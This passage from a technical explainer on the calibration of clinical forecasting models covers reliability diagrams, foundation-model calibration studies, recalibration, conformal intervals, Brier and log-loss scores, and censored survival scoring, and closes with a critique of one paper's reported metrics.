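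| Quantile | Among patients given the same 10% quantile, 10% of outcomes fall below it, and likewise at other levels |
| Auto-calibration | Among patients given the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
| Conditional on patient characteristics | Auto-calibration also holds within groups defined by age, diagnosis or other characteristics |

Auto-calibration implies all the forms above it. Marginal and probabilistic calibration do not imply each other, and forecasts can satisfy both without being auto-calibrated. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) constructed such forecasts for three groups, one of which receives a probability of 62.5% for an event that happens 55% of the time.

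The marginal forecast is auto-calibrated, because every patient receives the same distribution and the outcomes follow it. It fails only the last requirement. In the earlier hospital example, it assigned a 16% risk of low pressure to patients whose actual risk was 60%.

Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration as very difficult, if not impossible, to check for measured outcomes, and recommend combining several weaker checks. *Calibration tests beyond classification* proposes statistical tests of auto-calibration itself that work with any kind of predictive distribution, but a clinician cannot tell from a test alone which patients receive bad forecasts.

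### Reliability diagrams

Reliability diagrams check threshold and quantile calibration. For a threshold of 65 mm Hg, the evaluator plots each patient's forecast probability of being at or below 65 against the observed frequency among patients with similar forecasts. Researchers use the same plot for event risks.

To check a predicted quantile, such as the 25% quantile, the evaluator finds the value below which 25% of outcomes fell among patients with similar predictions, and plots it against each patient's predicted quantile. Both axes are in the unit of the outcome, and points on the diagonal indicate calibration.

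Both diagrams expose the errors in the last example:

| | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patients: probability at or below 65 mm Hg | 12.5% | 0% |
| Unstable patients: probability at or below 65 mm Hg | 37.5% | 50% |
| Stable patients: 25% quantile | 70 mm Hg | 75 mm Hg |
| Unstable patients: 25% quantile | 60 mm Hg | 55 mm Hg |

Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression to group similar predictions. They simulate outcomes from the forecasts, redraw the diagram many times and shade the range containing 90% of the results to show how far the diagram could depart from the diagonal by chance. They also split a quantile's miscalibration component into the part that could be removed by adding one constant to every prediction and the part that would remain. In this example, adding a constant would not help, because the predictions are too low for one group and too high for the other.

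### Studies of time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models are large models that learn from many kinds of data and then forecast new series without further training. Two studies have checked their calibration directly.

Adler and colleagues compared five of these models with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. They used six datasets, including six heart-rate series recorded during meditation and glucose readings taken every five minutes from 16 people. The models forecast 64 steps ahead, or just over five hours for glucose. In the table, a width of 1 means the intervals are as wide as the corresponding range of observed values.

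| Model | Glucose: calibration error | Glucose: interval width | Glucose: quantile loss | Heart rate: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.031 | 0.91 | 56.6 | 0.048 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.033 | 0.97 | 57.9 | 0.051 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.036 | 1.00 | 61.2 | 0.063 |
| YingLong | 0.042 | 0.76 | 58.4 | 0.077 |
| TimesFM | 0.050 | 1.00 | 58.2 | 0.052 |
| N-BEATS | 0.092 | 1.73 | 64.9 | 0.121 |
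| ARIMA | 0.141 | 1.97 | 56.3 | 0.204 |

The quantile loss, which approximates the CRPS up to scaling, was best for ARIMA on glucose even though ARIMA was the worst calibrated. ARIMA's central intervals were far too wide. Averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% levels, they contained about 78% of glucose readings instead of the expected 50%.

The foundation models were much better calibrated, but most of their glucose intervals were about as wide as the spread of all the readings, and so hardly sharper than a marginal forecast. The study's 13,840 glucose forecasts also came from only 16 people, so the results may generalise to other people less precisely than one would expect from so many forecasts.

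Some models make longer forecasts by using their own predictions as inputs, and all of those tested this way became overconfident. Simulating many complete trajectories gave better calibration than feeding back a fixed set of predicted quantiles.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from areas such as energy, traffic, weather and health. It calculated the error with all forecast steps pooled, for each step separately, and for each step with forecasts also grouped by the predicted quantile value. The table gives averages for five models.

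| Model | Steps pooled | Each step separately | Also grouped by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Separating the steps raised the error by an average of 40% across the 14 models. In the most striking example, a model forecasting hourly traffic speeds had a pooled error of only 0.008 because its errors cancelled over the 48 hours of each forecast, but its coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at particular hours. A hospital model could likewise be overconfident at 24 hours and underconfident at one hour, and still look calibrated overall.

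Grouping by predicted value revealed forecasts that were too extreme in both directions. When one model predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Part of the increase in the last column is noise, because the grouping uses the same outcomes as the check. Noise accounted for about two-thirds of the increase for datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows. A test that allowed for noise still found a significant increase in 65% of the model-dataset combinations where the researchers could run it.

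### Counting patients instead of readings

Clinical data usually contain many readings from each patient. If one patient's readings appear in both the training and test sets, the model can learn that patient's usual level, and the test results will overstate how well it performs on new patients. The evaluator should therefore put all of a patient's readings in the same set.

Repeated readings also make estimates look more precise than they are. If n patients contribute m forecasts each, the standard error of the estimated coverage is

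SE = √( c(1 − c) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (nm) )

Here c is the true coverage, and ρ is the correlation between hits and misses in the same patient. With one forecast per patient, estimating 90% coverage to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 140 patients. A margin of 2 points takes about 860, and 1 point about 3,500.

If 200 patients contribute 20 forecasts each and ρ is 0.3, treating the 4,000 forecasts as independent gives a margin of 0.9 points. The correct margin is 2.4 points, because the forecasts are only as informative as about 600 independent ones. More readings per patient would help little, because even with unlimited readings, a margin of 2 points would require about 260 patients.

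In practice, the evaluator can use a patient bootstrap, which does not require an estimate of ρ:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, keeping all the readings of each patient drawn.
2. Compute the coverage.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) reports the calibration of 80% intervals for 14 variables, separately at 1, 6, 24 and 72 hours.

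Results should also be reported separately for subgroups and levels of severity. For example, *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) checked PIT values and coverage within age bands. Small subgroups can reveal only large calibration errors. With 50 patients and one forecast each, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points at 90% coverage.

Severity has to be judged from information available when the model made the forecast, because grouping patients by the outcome makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. For instance, coverage would be zero in a group made up only of patients whose pressure fell below their 90% interval.

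### Measurements taken because a patient looks ill

Staff record some variables for nearly every patient and others only when they suspect a problem. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) examined five intensive-care databases. Heart rate was available for at least 98.7% of stays in every database, but lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that indicates tissue damage, was available for 28% to 83% of stays in the three databases that included it.

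Such selection can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a 10% chance of a high blood lactate. Staff measure lactate in 80% of patients whose level is high and 20% of the others. Among the measured patients, 31% have a high level, so the model appears to understate the risk threefold. Recalibrating it on those measurements would make it overstate the risk for patients in general.

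One solution is to check the model on measurements that staff take on a fixed schedule. Another is to weight each measured patient by the inverse of the probability of being measured, so that a patient with a 20% chance counts as five. Weighting works only if the records include the reasons staff ordered the test, and they may not include a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell.

If a dataset fills gaps by repeating the last reading, the repeated values can make a patient look more predictable than they are. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of intensive-care forecasting, defined a separate analysis for directly observed values because staff measured lactate and blood clotting much less often than routine vital signs.

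### Recalibration

Quantile recalibration uses the PIT values from a separate set of patients to correct future forecasts. If 17% of those patients had a PIT at or below 0.1, a stated cumulative probability of 10% becomes 17%. In general, the method replaces the forecast CDF F(x) with Ĥ(F(x)), where Ĥ(p) is the share of those patients with a PIT at or below p.

Suppose a model forecasts a mean of 72 mm Hg for the patient in septic shock, with a standard deviation of 6 when the correct value is 8. The forecast then implies a 12% chance of a pressure at or below 65. If the model makes the same relative error for every patient, recalibration raises this to the correct 19%.

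The method applies one correction to all patients, so it can't repair errors that cancel between them. In the example with stable and unstable patients, the PIT histogram is already flat, so recalibration would change nothing. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves a related limit for forecasts at several horizons. Cancellation creates a gap between the error for each horizon and the pooled error, and no single correction can reduce the average error per horizon below half that gap. A separate correction for each horizon would avoid this limit but needs enough patients at each one.

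The same study fitted a single correction on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested it on later ones. The pooled error fell 37%, the error for each step fell 19%, and the error grouped by predicted value fell 15%. The error for each step fell in only 62% of model-dataset combinations.

When the researchers chose the calibration windows at random instead, the pooled error fell by 67%. A random split can therefore greatly exaggerate how well recalibration will work in the future. Hospitals should fit the correction on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

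### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction also uses past errors, but it guarantees average coverage even if the model's distributions have the wrong shape. For 90% intervals and 99 calibration patients, one simple version works as follows:

1. Compute the absolute error of the model's prediction for each calibration patient.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. (The rank is 0.9 × (99 + 1), rounded up if necessary.)
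3. For a new patient, add and subtract that error from the prediction.

If the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The interval therefore contains the outcome with 90% probability, or slightly more if errors can tie. Dheur and Ben Taieb show that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, which helps explain why it worked well in their experiments.

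The guarantee holds on average over new patients and possible calibration sets. With a single calibration set of 99 patients, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The method above does not guarantee 90% coverage for each patient. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg for half the patients and 16 mm Hg for the rest. With many calibration patients, the method gives everyone an interval of plus or minus 20.5 mm Hg. This interval contains almost every outcome in the first group and 80% in the second, for an average of 90%.

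Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation can narrow the intervals for stable patients and widen them for unstable ones, but this helps only if the predicted standard deviation is larger for patients who are harder to predict. The lesion-size study used both scaled and unscaled errors. It took one error score from each calibration patient, because several scans from one person are not exchangeable with a scan from someone new. It did not report the PIT error or NLL after the conformal step, because a conformal interval is not a full distribution.

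Exchangeability can also fail when a hospital changes its treatments or admits sicker patients. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) identifies changing conditions and dependence between successive errors as major obstacles to maintaining coverage. Some methods widen or shift the intervals as new errors arrive, but coverage can be correct over the long run and still be wrong for shorter periods. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) illustrates this by tracking three foundation models' coverage over successive runs of 100 forecasts of daily bicycle rentals. A similar check on a hospital's recent patients could show that the intervals had become too narrow during an outbreak, even if coverage for the whole year was still 90%.

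## What changes when the outcome is an event or a survival time?

Many clinical forecasts concern an event, such as whether a patient will die within 30 days or when a tumour will start growing again. For a yes-or-no outcome, the CRPS becomes the Brier score and the NLL becomes log loss.

The outcome equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the stated risk. Between 0 and 1, the forecast CDF equals 1 − p, and the step function for the outcome is 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't. The two curves agree everywhere else, so the CRPS is (1 − p)² for a patient who has the event and p² for one who doesn't. The corresponding log losses are −log p and −log(1 − p).

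The table gives both scores for a patient who has the event.

| Stated risk | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score hardly separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, because it can't exceed 1. Log loss, when the event occurs, rises by 2.30 nats with every tenfold reduction in the predicted risk. If a model predicts a 0.1% risk for patients whose true risk is 1%, the error raises their expected Brier score by less than 1% and their expected log loss by 25%.

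### Scores depend on how common the event is

A model that gives every patient the overall incidence has these expected scores:

| Incidence | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A Brier score of 0.01 may therefore mean only that the event is rare. The scaled Brier score partly corrects for this. To calculate it, divide the model's Brier score by the score from the table and subtract the result from 1. A model that predicts the incidence for every patient gets 0.

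Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, used simulations to correct several common misreadings:

- A lower score on different patients need not mean a better model. A model that overstated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. A perfect model of who smokes scored 0.168, because smoking was more common and harder to predict.
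- Matching the incidence doesn't make the comparison fair. In two populations with an incidence of 50%, a model with errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 where risks ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. A perfect model scored 0.200 where more of the risks lay near 50%.
- A low score doesn't establish calibration. Adding 10 points to every risk gave the same median score, 0.176, as randomly adding or subtracting 10 points. The average stated risk was about 10 points too high in one case and correct in the other.
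- A score close to that of the incidence-only model doesn't make a model useless. The perfect osteoporosis model beat the incidence-only score by only about 0.01, and in roughly 2% of simulated samples of 300 patients it did worse.
- A score of 0 is not the mark of a perfect model. It requires forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% that all come true, which in medicine more likely points to a mistake in the data.

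Hoessly also repeats an example in which the Brier score conflicts with most people's judgement. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and a forecast of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. The expected log loss reverses this ranking because it is infinite for the forecast of 0%.

### Four levels of calibration

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration for event risks. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

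Mean calibration, or calibration in the large, requires the average stated risk to equal the incidence. ADNEX failed this check, because there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. It is the value of *a* that best fits

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of the stated risk

A positive intercept means that the stated risks are too low on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which means the actual odds were about 2.2 times the stated odds, so a stated risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, so an error of this size could change treatment.

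Weak calibration also requires the risks to have the right spread. The evaluator fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk

where *b* is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and *a* = 0, patients given a 90% risk have the event 75% of the time, and those given 10% have it 25% of the time. A slope above 1 means that the risks are too close together. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so its main fault was the shift.

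The calibration slope can reveal errors that other summaries miss. In the earlier example with stated risks of 10% and 30%, the slope is 0.26, although Spiegelhalter's test gave exactly zero.

Moderate calibration requires that, among patients given a risk of *x*, a share *x* have the event. This is auto-calibration for a yes-or-no outcome. A model can have a perfect intercept and slope and still fail, as with these three groups of equal size:

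| Stated risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% |

The errors cancel in both fitted equations, so the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows these errors. The evaluator can draw one without grouping patients by fitting a flexible curve, such as a spline, to the outcomes as a function of predicted risk. Points above the diagonal mean that the model understates risk. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. The curve's shape depends on how much the method smooths, and it needs a confidence band because it can be unreliable where there are few patients.

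Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics in the model. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice, but evaluators can get closer by drawing separate calibration plots for important subgroups, as the team did for women before and after menopause.

### Why ECE and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test mislead

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of patients. Like Murphy's method, it depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins and risks near 20%, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.07 in 200 patients and 0.02 in 2,000.

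In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner show that this bias is particularly sensitive to sample size for well-calibrated models, so the ECE can be a badly wrong measure of how much recalibration helped. They recommend measuring the fall in a proper score instead. That fall reflects only better calibration, as long as recalibration keeps different forecasts different.

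Many papers calculate the ECE only from the probability of the predicted class, which can hide errors in the stated risks. Suppose half the patients have a stated risk of 20% and an actual risk of 10%, and the other half have a stated risk of 80% and an actual risk of 70%. The model overstates every risk by 10 percentage points. But the predicted class has a probability of 80% for every patient, and it is correct for 90% of patients in the first half and 70% in the second. Overall accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as the predicted probability, so the ECE is zero.

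The Hosmer-Lemeshow test also sorts patients into groups, usually ten. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected events, each divided by its expected variance, and converts the total to a p-value. The result depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose all the stated risks are near 20% and 2 percentage points too low. With ten groups of new patients, a statistic above 18.3 is significant at the 5% level. The error adds about 0.5 to the expected statistic with 200 patients and about 50 with 20,000. The model would probably pass the test in the smaller study and fail it in the larger one, although its risks are equally wrong in both. The p-value also doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low.

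Classification accuracy can worsen when calibration improves. When Van Calster and colleagues refitted ADNEX's intercept and slope on the validation patients, the Brier score and log loss improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. Accuracy gives unnecessary extensive surgery the same weight as a missed cancer, whereas a 10% threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times as bad.

### Censoring

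A survival model forecasts the time until an event. Its survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event happens after time t, so S(t) = 1 − F(t). Follow-up often ends before the event, because the study closes or the patient moves away. The evaluator then knows only that the event had not happened by that time, which is called right censoring.

Simple ways of handling these patients can make a calibrated model look wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true two-year risk of 40%, with the same risk in each year for those still event-free. Follow-up lasts two years for half of them and one year for the other half, chosen at random:

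- 226 patients have the event in the first year.
- 387 leave the study event-free after one year.
- 87 have the event in the second year.
- 300 are still event-free after two years.

Leaving out the 387 patients whose follow-up ended at one year gives an observed risk of 313 in 613, or 51%. Counting them as event-free gives 31%. The Kaplan-Meier method gives the right answer by estimating the risk in each period among patients still under observation. In the first year, 77.4% of all patients remain event-free. Of the other 387, who were followed through the second year, 77.5% remain event-free, so the two-year risk is 1 − 0.774 × 0.775 = 40%. Repeating this calculation within groups of patients with similar predicted risks gives a calibration plot at two years. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) recommends predicting time to an event rather than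 a yes-or-no outcome, partly because it makes better use of patients with short follow-up.

The Kaplan-Meier calculation assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as those who stay. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of censoring. Under random censoring, the time follow-up ends is unrelated to the event time. Under independent censoring, the two times are unrelated among patients with the same recorded characteristics, such as tumour grade. Under dependent censoring, something unrecorded affects both, as when patients stop attending because they feel too ill. It is generally impossible to tell from the data which kind applies.

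Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't match their stated aims. The most common measure was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose predicted risks are in the right order. Doubling every predicted survival time doesn't change the C-index.

### The censored likelihood

NLL adapts easily to censoring. If the event happens at time y, the score is still −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. If follow-up ends at time c without the event, the score is −log S(c), where S(c) is the forecast probability that the event happens after c.

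Suppose a model forecasts an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. The negative log-likelihood is 3.59 if the patient has the event at 10 months and 0.42 if follow-up ends at 10 months without the event. Mean scores from studies with different amounts of censoring are therefore not comparable.

Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper under independent censoring. For a patient whose follow-up would end at c, the possible observations are an exact time up to c or the single outcome "later than c". The score is the ordinary NLL of whichever is observed, so the true distribution has the lowest expected score. But many survival models give probabilities only at fixed times, so their score depends on how the evaluator interpolates a density.

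Censoring also affects the comparison between NLL and predictive entropy. The exponential forecast above has an entropy of 4.18 nats. If follow-up always ends at 12 months and the forecast is exactly right, its expected censored NLL is 1.64 nats. An evaluator who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the forecast was far too wide. The correct comparison uses the entropy of the forecast after the same censoring, which is also 1.64 nats.

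### The Survival-CRPS

Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Countdown Regression*, proposed a version of CRPS for censored data:

Survival-CRPS = ∫₀^y F(s)² ds + δ ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

Here y is the time of the event or the end of follow-up, and δ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if the patient was censored. For a censored patient, the score penalises only the forecast probability of an event before the end of follow-up.

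They trained neural networks to forecast time to death from the records of about 3 million patients, only 2.6% of whom had a recorded date of death. Some versions used the extra assumption that everyone dies by age 120. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. (This slope comes from a line relating forecast cumulative probabilities to observed frequencies, not from the log-odds equation above.)

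| Training score | Calibration slope | Relative spread | Mean probability of living past 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored likelihood | 1.125 | 18.42 | 75.4% |
| Censored likelihood, death by 120 | 1.139 | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Survival-CRPS | 1.003 | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| Survival-CRPS, death by 120 | 0.959 | 0.30 | 0.5% |

Avati and colleagues concluded that the Survival-CRPS gave sharper forecasts while maintaining calibration. Adding the age limit to the first model removed most of the absurdity from its forecasts without changing the type of score. In a second set of 51,015 hospital admissions, with 70% censoring, the Survival-CRPS reduced the relative spread only from 2.22 to 1.80.

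They also stated that the Survival-CRPS was proper, but Rindt and colleagues later refuted this. Suppose follow-up always ends at 12 months. Patients who have the event by then add a penalty for any forecast probability of remaining event-free beyond 12 months, and patients who are still event-free add nothing to offset it. A forecaster can therefore improve the score by predicting that everyone who is event-free at month 12 will have the event immediately afterwards.

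In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true survival times had a mean of about 100 and follow-up had a mean of 10. The true distribution had a Survival-CRPS of 3.88, but a false one with a mean of 25 scored better, at 1.65. The true distribution scored better on the censored likelihood.

The narrow forecasts in the 2018 experiment may therefore partly reflect a score that rewards predicting death too early. The calibration slopes don't rule this out, because the check excluded each patient from all times after their follow-up ended, much like leaving out the 387 patients above. If the same check were applied to Rindt and colleagues' simulated data, over 99% of the remaining patients would have died by the median of the true distribution, instead of 50%.

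Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, corrected the score by censoring the forecast in the same way as the data. If follow-up always ends at c, the second integral stops at c. If the end of follow-up varies, the score becomes

∫₀^y F(s)² ds + δ ∫_y^∞ [G(s)/G(y)] (1 − F(s))² ds

where G(s) is the probability that follow-up lasts beyond s. The ratio is the chance that a patient still under observation at y would also have been under observation at s. In the simulation just described, the corrected score has an expected value of 0.76 for the true distribution and 1.31 for the false one.

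The corrected score is proper under independent censoring, but only for times within the possible range of follow-up. If every patient's follow-up ends within two years, no score can test a forecast of five-year risk. The mean survival time usually also depends on the untested part of the survival curve, beyond the end of follow-up.

### Weighting for censoring

The usual Brier score for survival data also relies on G. For a chosen time τ, such as two years, each patient contributes:

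- S(τ)² / G(y), if the event happened at time y, no later than τ
- F(τ)² / G(τ), if the patient was still under observation and event-free at τ
- nothing, if follow-up ended earlier without the event

The weights let the patients who remain under observation stand in for similar patients who left. In the example of 1,000 patients, everyone had at least one year of follow-up but only half had two. The 226 first-year events therefore count once, while the 87 second-year events and the 300 event-free patients count twice. The weighted total is 1,000 patients with 400 events, which gives the true risk of 40%. Averaging the score over a range of times gives the integrated Brier score.

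Evaluators usually estimate one G for all patients with the Kaplan-Meier method, treating the end of follow-up as the event. This fails if some kinds of patient leave earlier than others. Rindt and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of patients were never censored and the rest usually left early. Every patient had a mean survival time of 10, but a false forecast of 4 for those who left early improved the Brier score at time 4 from 0.220 to 0.204. A separate G for each kind of patient would fix this, but then the evaluation would depend on a second model, which may also be wrong.

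The weights must not come from the forecast under evaluation. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proved that censored versions of four common scores are proper under certain conditions. Jonkers and colleagues tested these scores in four simulated settings. With weights from the true event distribution, the scores always ranked the true forecast first. When the weights came from each forecast being scored, some scores ranked the true forecast second, or last of five. Evaluators should therefore estimate G separately and use the same estimate for every model.

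Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the weighted Brier score can be improper even with a perfectly known G, if some patients never have the event during follow-up. By their formula, the best-scoring forecast then understates survival. But their calculation gives no penalty to patients who have neither an event nor a censoring time. Studies normally record such patients as censored on the closing date, and the bias then disappears for any τ before that date. They also recommend using at least 50 to 100 test patients and stopping the integrated score at, for example, the 80th percentile of follow-up. This advice is still sensible, because G is small late in a study and a few patients therefore get very large weights.

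Weighting based on recorded characteristics cannot correct for dependent censoring. Jonkers and colleagues forecast the time to acute kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ended at discharge or death. Doctors discharge patients who are recovering, so when observation ends is related to the risk of injury unless the recorded variables capture how ill each patient is. If they don't, as the researchers acknowledge, the scores describe performance under that hospital's pattern of discharges and deaths, not the risk of injury if every patient had stayed.

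### D-calibration

D-calibration, short for distributional calibration, adapts the PIT histogram to survival times. The evaluator calculates the forecast survival probability at each patient's event time and sorts these values into ten equal-width bins. If the model is calibrated and there is no censoring, each bin should hold about 10% of patients. A chi-squared test measures the departure from that pattern.

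A censored patient has no observed event time, so the method divides that patient among the bins according to the forecast. If the forecast survival probability was 0.35 when follow-up ended, the probability at the unknown event time must lie between 0 and 0.35. The method spreads the patient evenly over that range, placing 29% in each of the three lowest bins and 14% in the fourth.

This step assumes that the forecast is right about everything after follow-up ends. Avati and colleagues warned that it makes calibration look too good when most patients are censored. Suppose 200 patients each have a predicted one-year risk of 5% and a true risk of 10%, and follow-up ends after one year. On average, 20 patients have the event, twice as many as predicted. The other 180 each have a forecast survival probability of 0.95 at the end of follow-up, so the method spreads them almost evenly over the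 ten bins. The top bin then holds 29.5 patients and each of the others holds 18.9. The chi-squared statistic is 5.0, far below the 16.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. Comparing the 20 events with the 10 expected would reveal the error, because the difference is more than three standard errors.

Errors in different groups of patients can also cancel in D-calibration, as they can in the PIT histogram. A calibration plot at the time that matters for treatment, with a Kaplan-Meier estimate for each group of patients with similar forecasts, can detect the doubled risk and many of the errors that cancel.

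## Do recent clinical forecasting papers show the calibration they claim?

Some recent clinical forecasting papers infer good calibration from a low score without comparing predicted probabilities with outcomes. The 2025 study by Aslanimoghanloo and colleagues is a useful example because it reports CRPS, NLL and predictive entropy, and includes enough figures for readers to test its conclusions.

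### Forecasts of lung cancer and vital signs

The model represents a patient's condition as a hidden state that follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which one term gives the expected direction of change and another adds random fluctuations. The researchers compared it with an ordinary differential equation (ODE) model, which has no random term, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which updates the state in discrete steps. All three used the same encoder and decoder, so the comparison isolates the effect of how each model updates the hidden state.

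The first test used simulated lung cancer patients, observed weekly for a year. The models received the first half of each patient's record and forecast the second half. The observations were a noisy count of cancer cells and a performance-status grade from 0 to 5, with no direct measurement of tumour volume.

| Outcome | Measure | SDE | ODE | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance status | Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
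| Performance status | Predictive entropy | 4.56 | 6.43 | 8.56 |
| Tumour volume | Root mean square error (RMSE) | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.57 |
| Tumour volume | CRPS | 17.35 | 23.53 | 29.22 |
| Cell count | RMSE | 4.25 | 4.68 | 4.66 |
| Cell count | NLL | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The SDE model did best on every measure, and again when the simulation was noisier. The LSTM had better accuracy and smaller point errors when noise was low or few observations were missing. These results are reasonable evidence that modelling random fluctuations helps in noisy systems.

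However, the paper also concludes from these results that the SDE model's uncertainty estimates are "well-calibrated", and later says that lower CRPS values indicate good calibration. An appendix describes lower entropy as a sign of more confident and accurate predictions. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, test these statements using its published figures.

### Entropy and accuracy under different noise levels

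Entropy contains no information about the outcome, so it can fall while accuracy gets worse. That happened in the simulation:

| Noise | SDE: accuracy | SDE: entropy | ODE: accuracy | ODE: entropy | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.61 | 7.01 | 0.64 | 7.88 | 0.67 | 7.12 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 4.56 | 0.47 | 6.43 | 0.44 | 8.56 |
| High | 0.36 | 8.33 | 0.29 | 11.04 | 0.21 | 17.23 |

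When noise rose from low to moderate, the SDE model's entropy fell by a third while its accuracy fell from 61% to 56%. That drop is small compared with the variation in the results (±17 and ±8 percentage points). The pattern is clearer in the ODE model, whose entropy fell by 18% while its accuracy fell from 64% to 47%. At low noise, the SDE model had the lowest entropy and the lowest accuracy of the three models.

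Entropy was still a rough guide to accuracy overall. The paper also varied the share of missing observations, and across all 15 combinations of model and condition, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy is −0.86. Harder conditions usually made the models both less certain and less accurate, but there were exceptions, so a reader can't infer one from the other.

### Scores on unexplained scales

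The entropy values are also too large to be averages per forecast. With six grades, entropy can't exceed log 6 = 1.79 nats, or 2.58 bits, yet the SDE model's value in the main table is 4.56. Perhaps the researchers added up the entropies of several weekly forecasts, but the appendix defines entropy only for a single forecast.

The number of forecasts in each sum would matter. If a forecast has an entropy of H nats, its most likely category has a probability of at least 1 − H/(2 log 2). The SDE model was right 56% of the time. For its average confidence to match, its average entropy would have to be at least 0.61 nats, so a total of 4.56 could cover at most seven forecasts.

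The forecast period was about 26 weeks, and the main experiment removed half of the time points. If the total entropy covers the remaining 13 weeks, the average entropy is 0.35 nats and the average confidence is at least 75%. The model would then be badly overconfident, and its low entropy would reflect that overconfidence.

The tumour CRPS raises a similar question, because the SDE model's CRPS is 17.35 and its RMSE is 4.27. A calibrated model's mean CRPS can't exceed its RMSE if both use the same scale and the same forecasts. This is because a calibrated forecast scores at least as well on average as a point forecast of its mean, whose CRPS is the absolute error, and mean absolute error can't exceed RMSE.

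This gap seems more likely to come from the researchers summing or rescaling the CRPS than from extremely wide forecasts. A normal forecast with errors this small would need a standard deviation of about 74 to score 17.35, but the simulated tumours had an average carrying capacity of only 100. In explaining their results, the researchers also say that the ODE model is limited to single-valued predictions and that the LSTM's trajectories lose variance over time. The CRPS of such forecasts should be close to their mean absolute error, so no more than about 5, but the table gives 23.53 and 29.22.

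The NLL for cell counts is suspiciously small. A Poisson distribution gives any count above zero a probability of at most 37%, so each such count adds at least 1 nat. A complete NLL averaging 0.08 would require at least 92% of the counts to be zero, which is hard to reconcile with an RMSE of 4.25 cells. The printed formula sums the NLL over all counts, which would make the total even larger. The printed CRPS formula also has its sign reversed, so it would give negative scores, and the code presumably used a different version.

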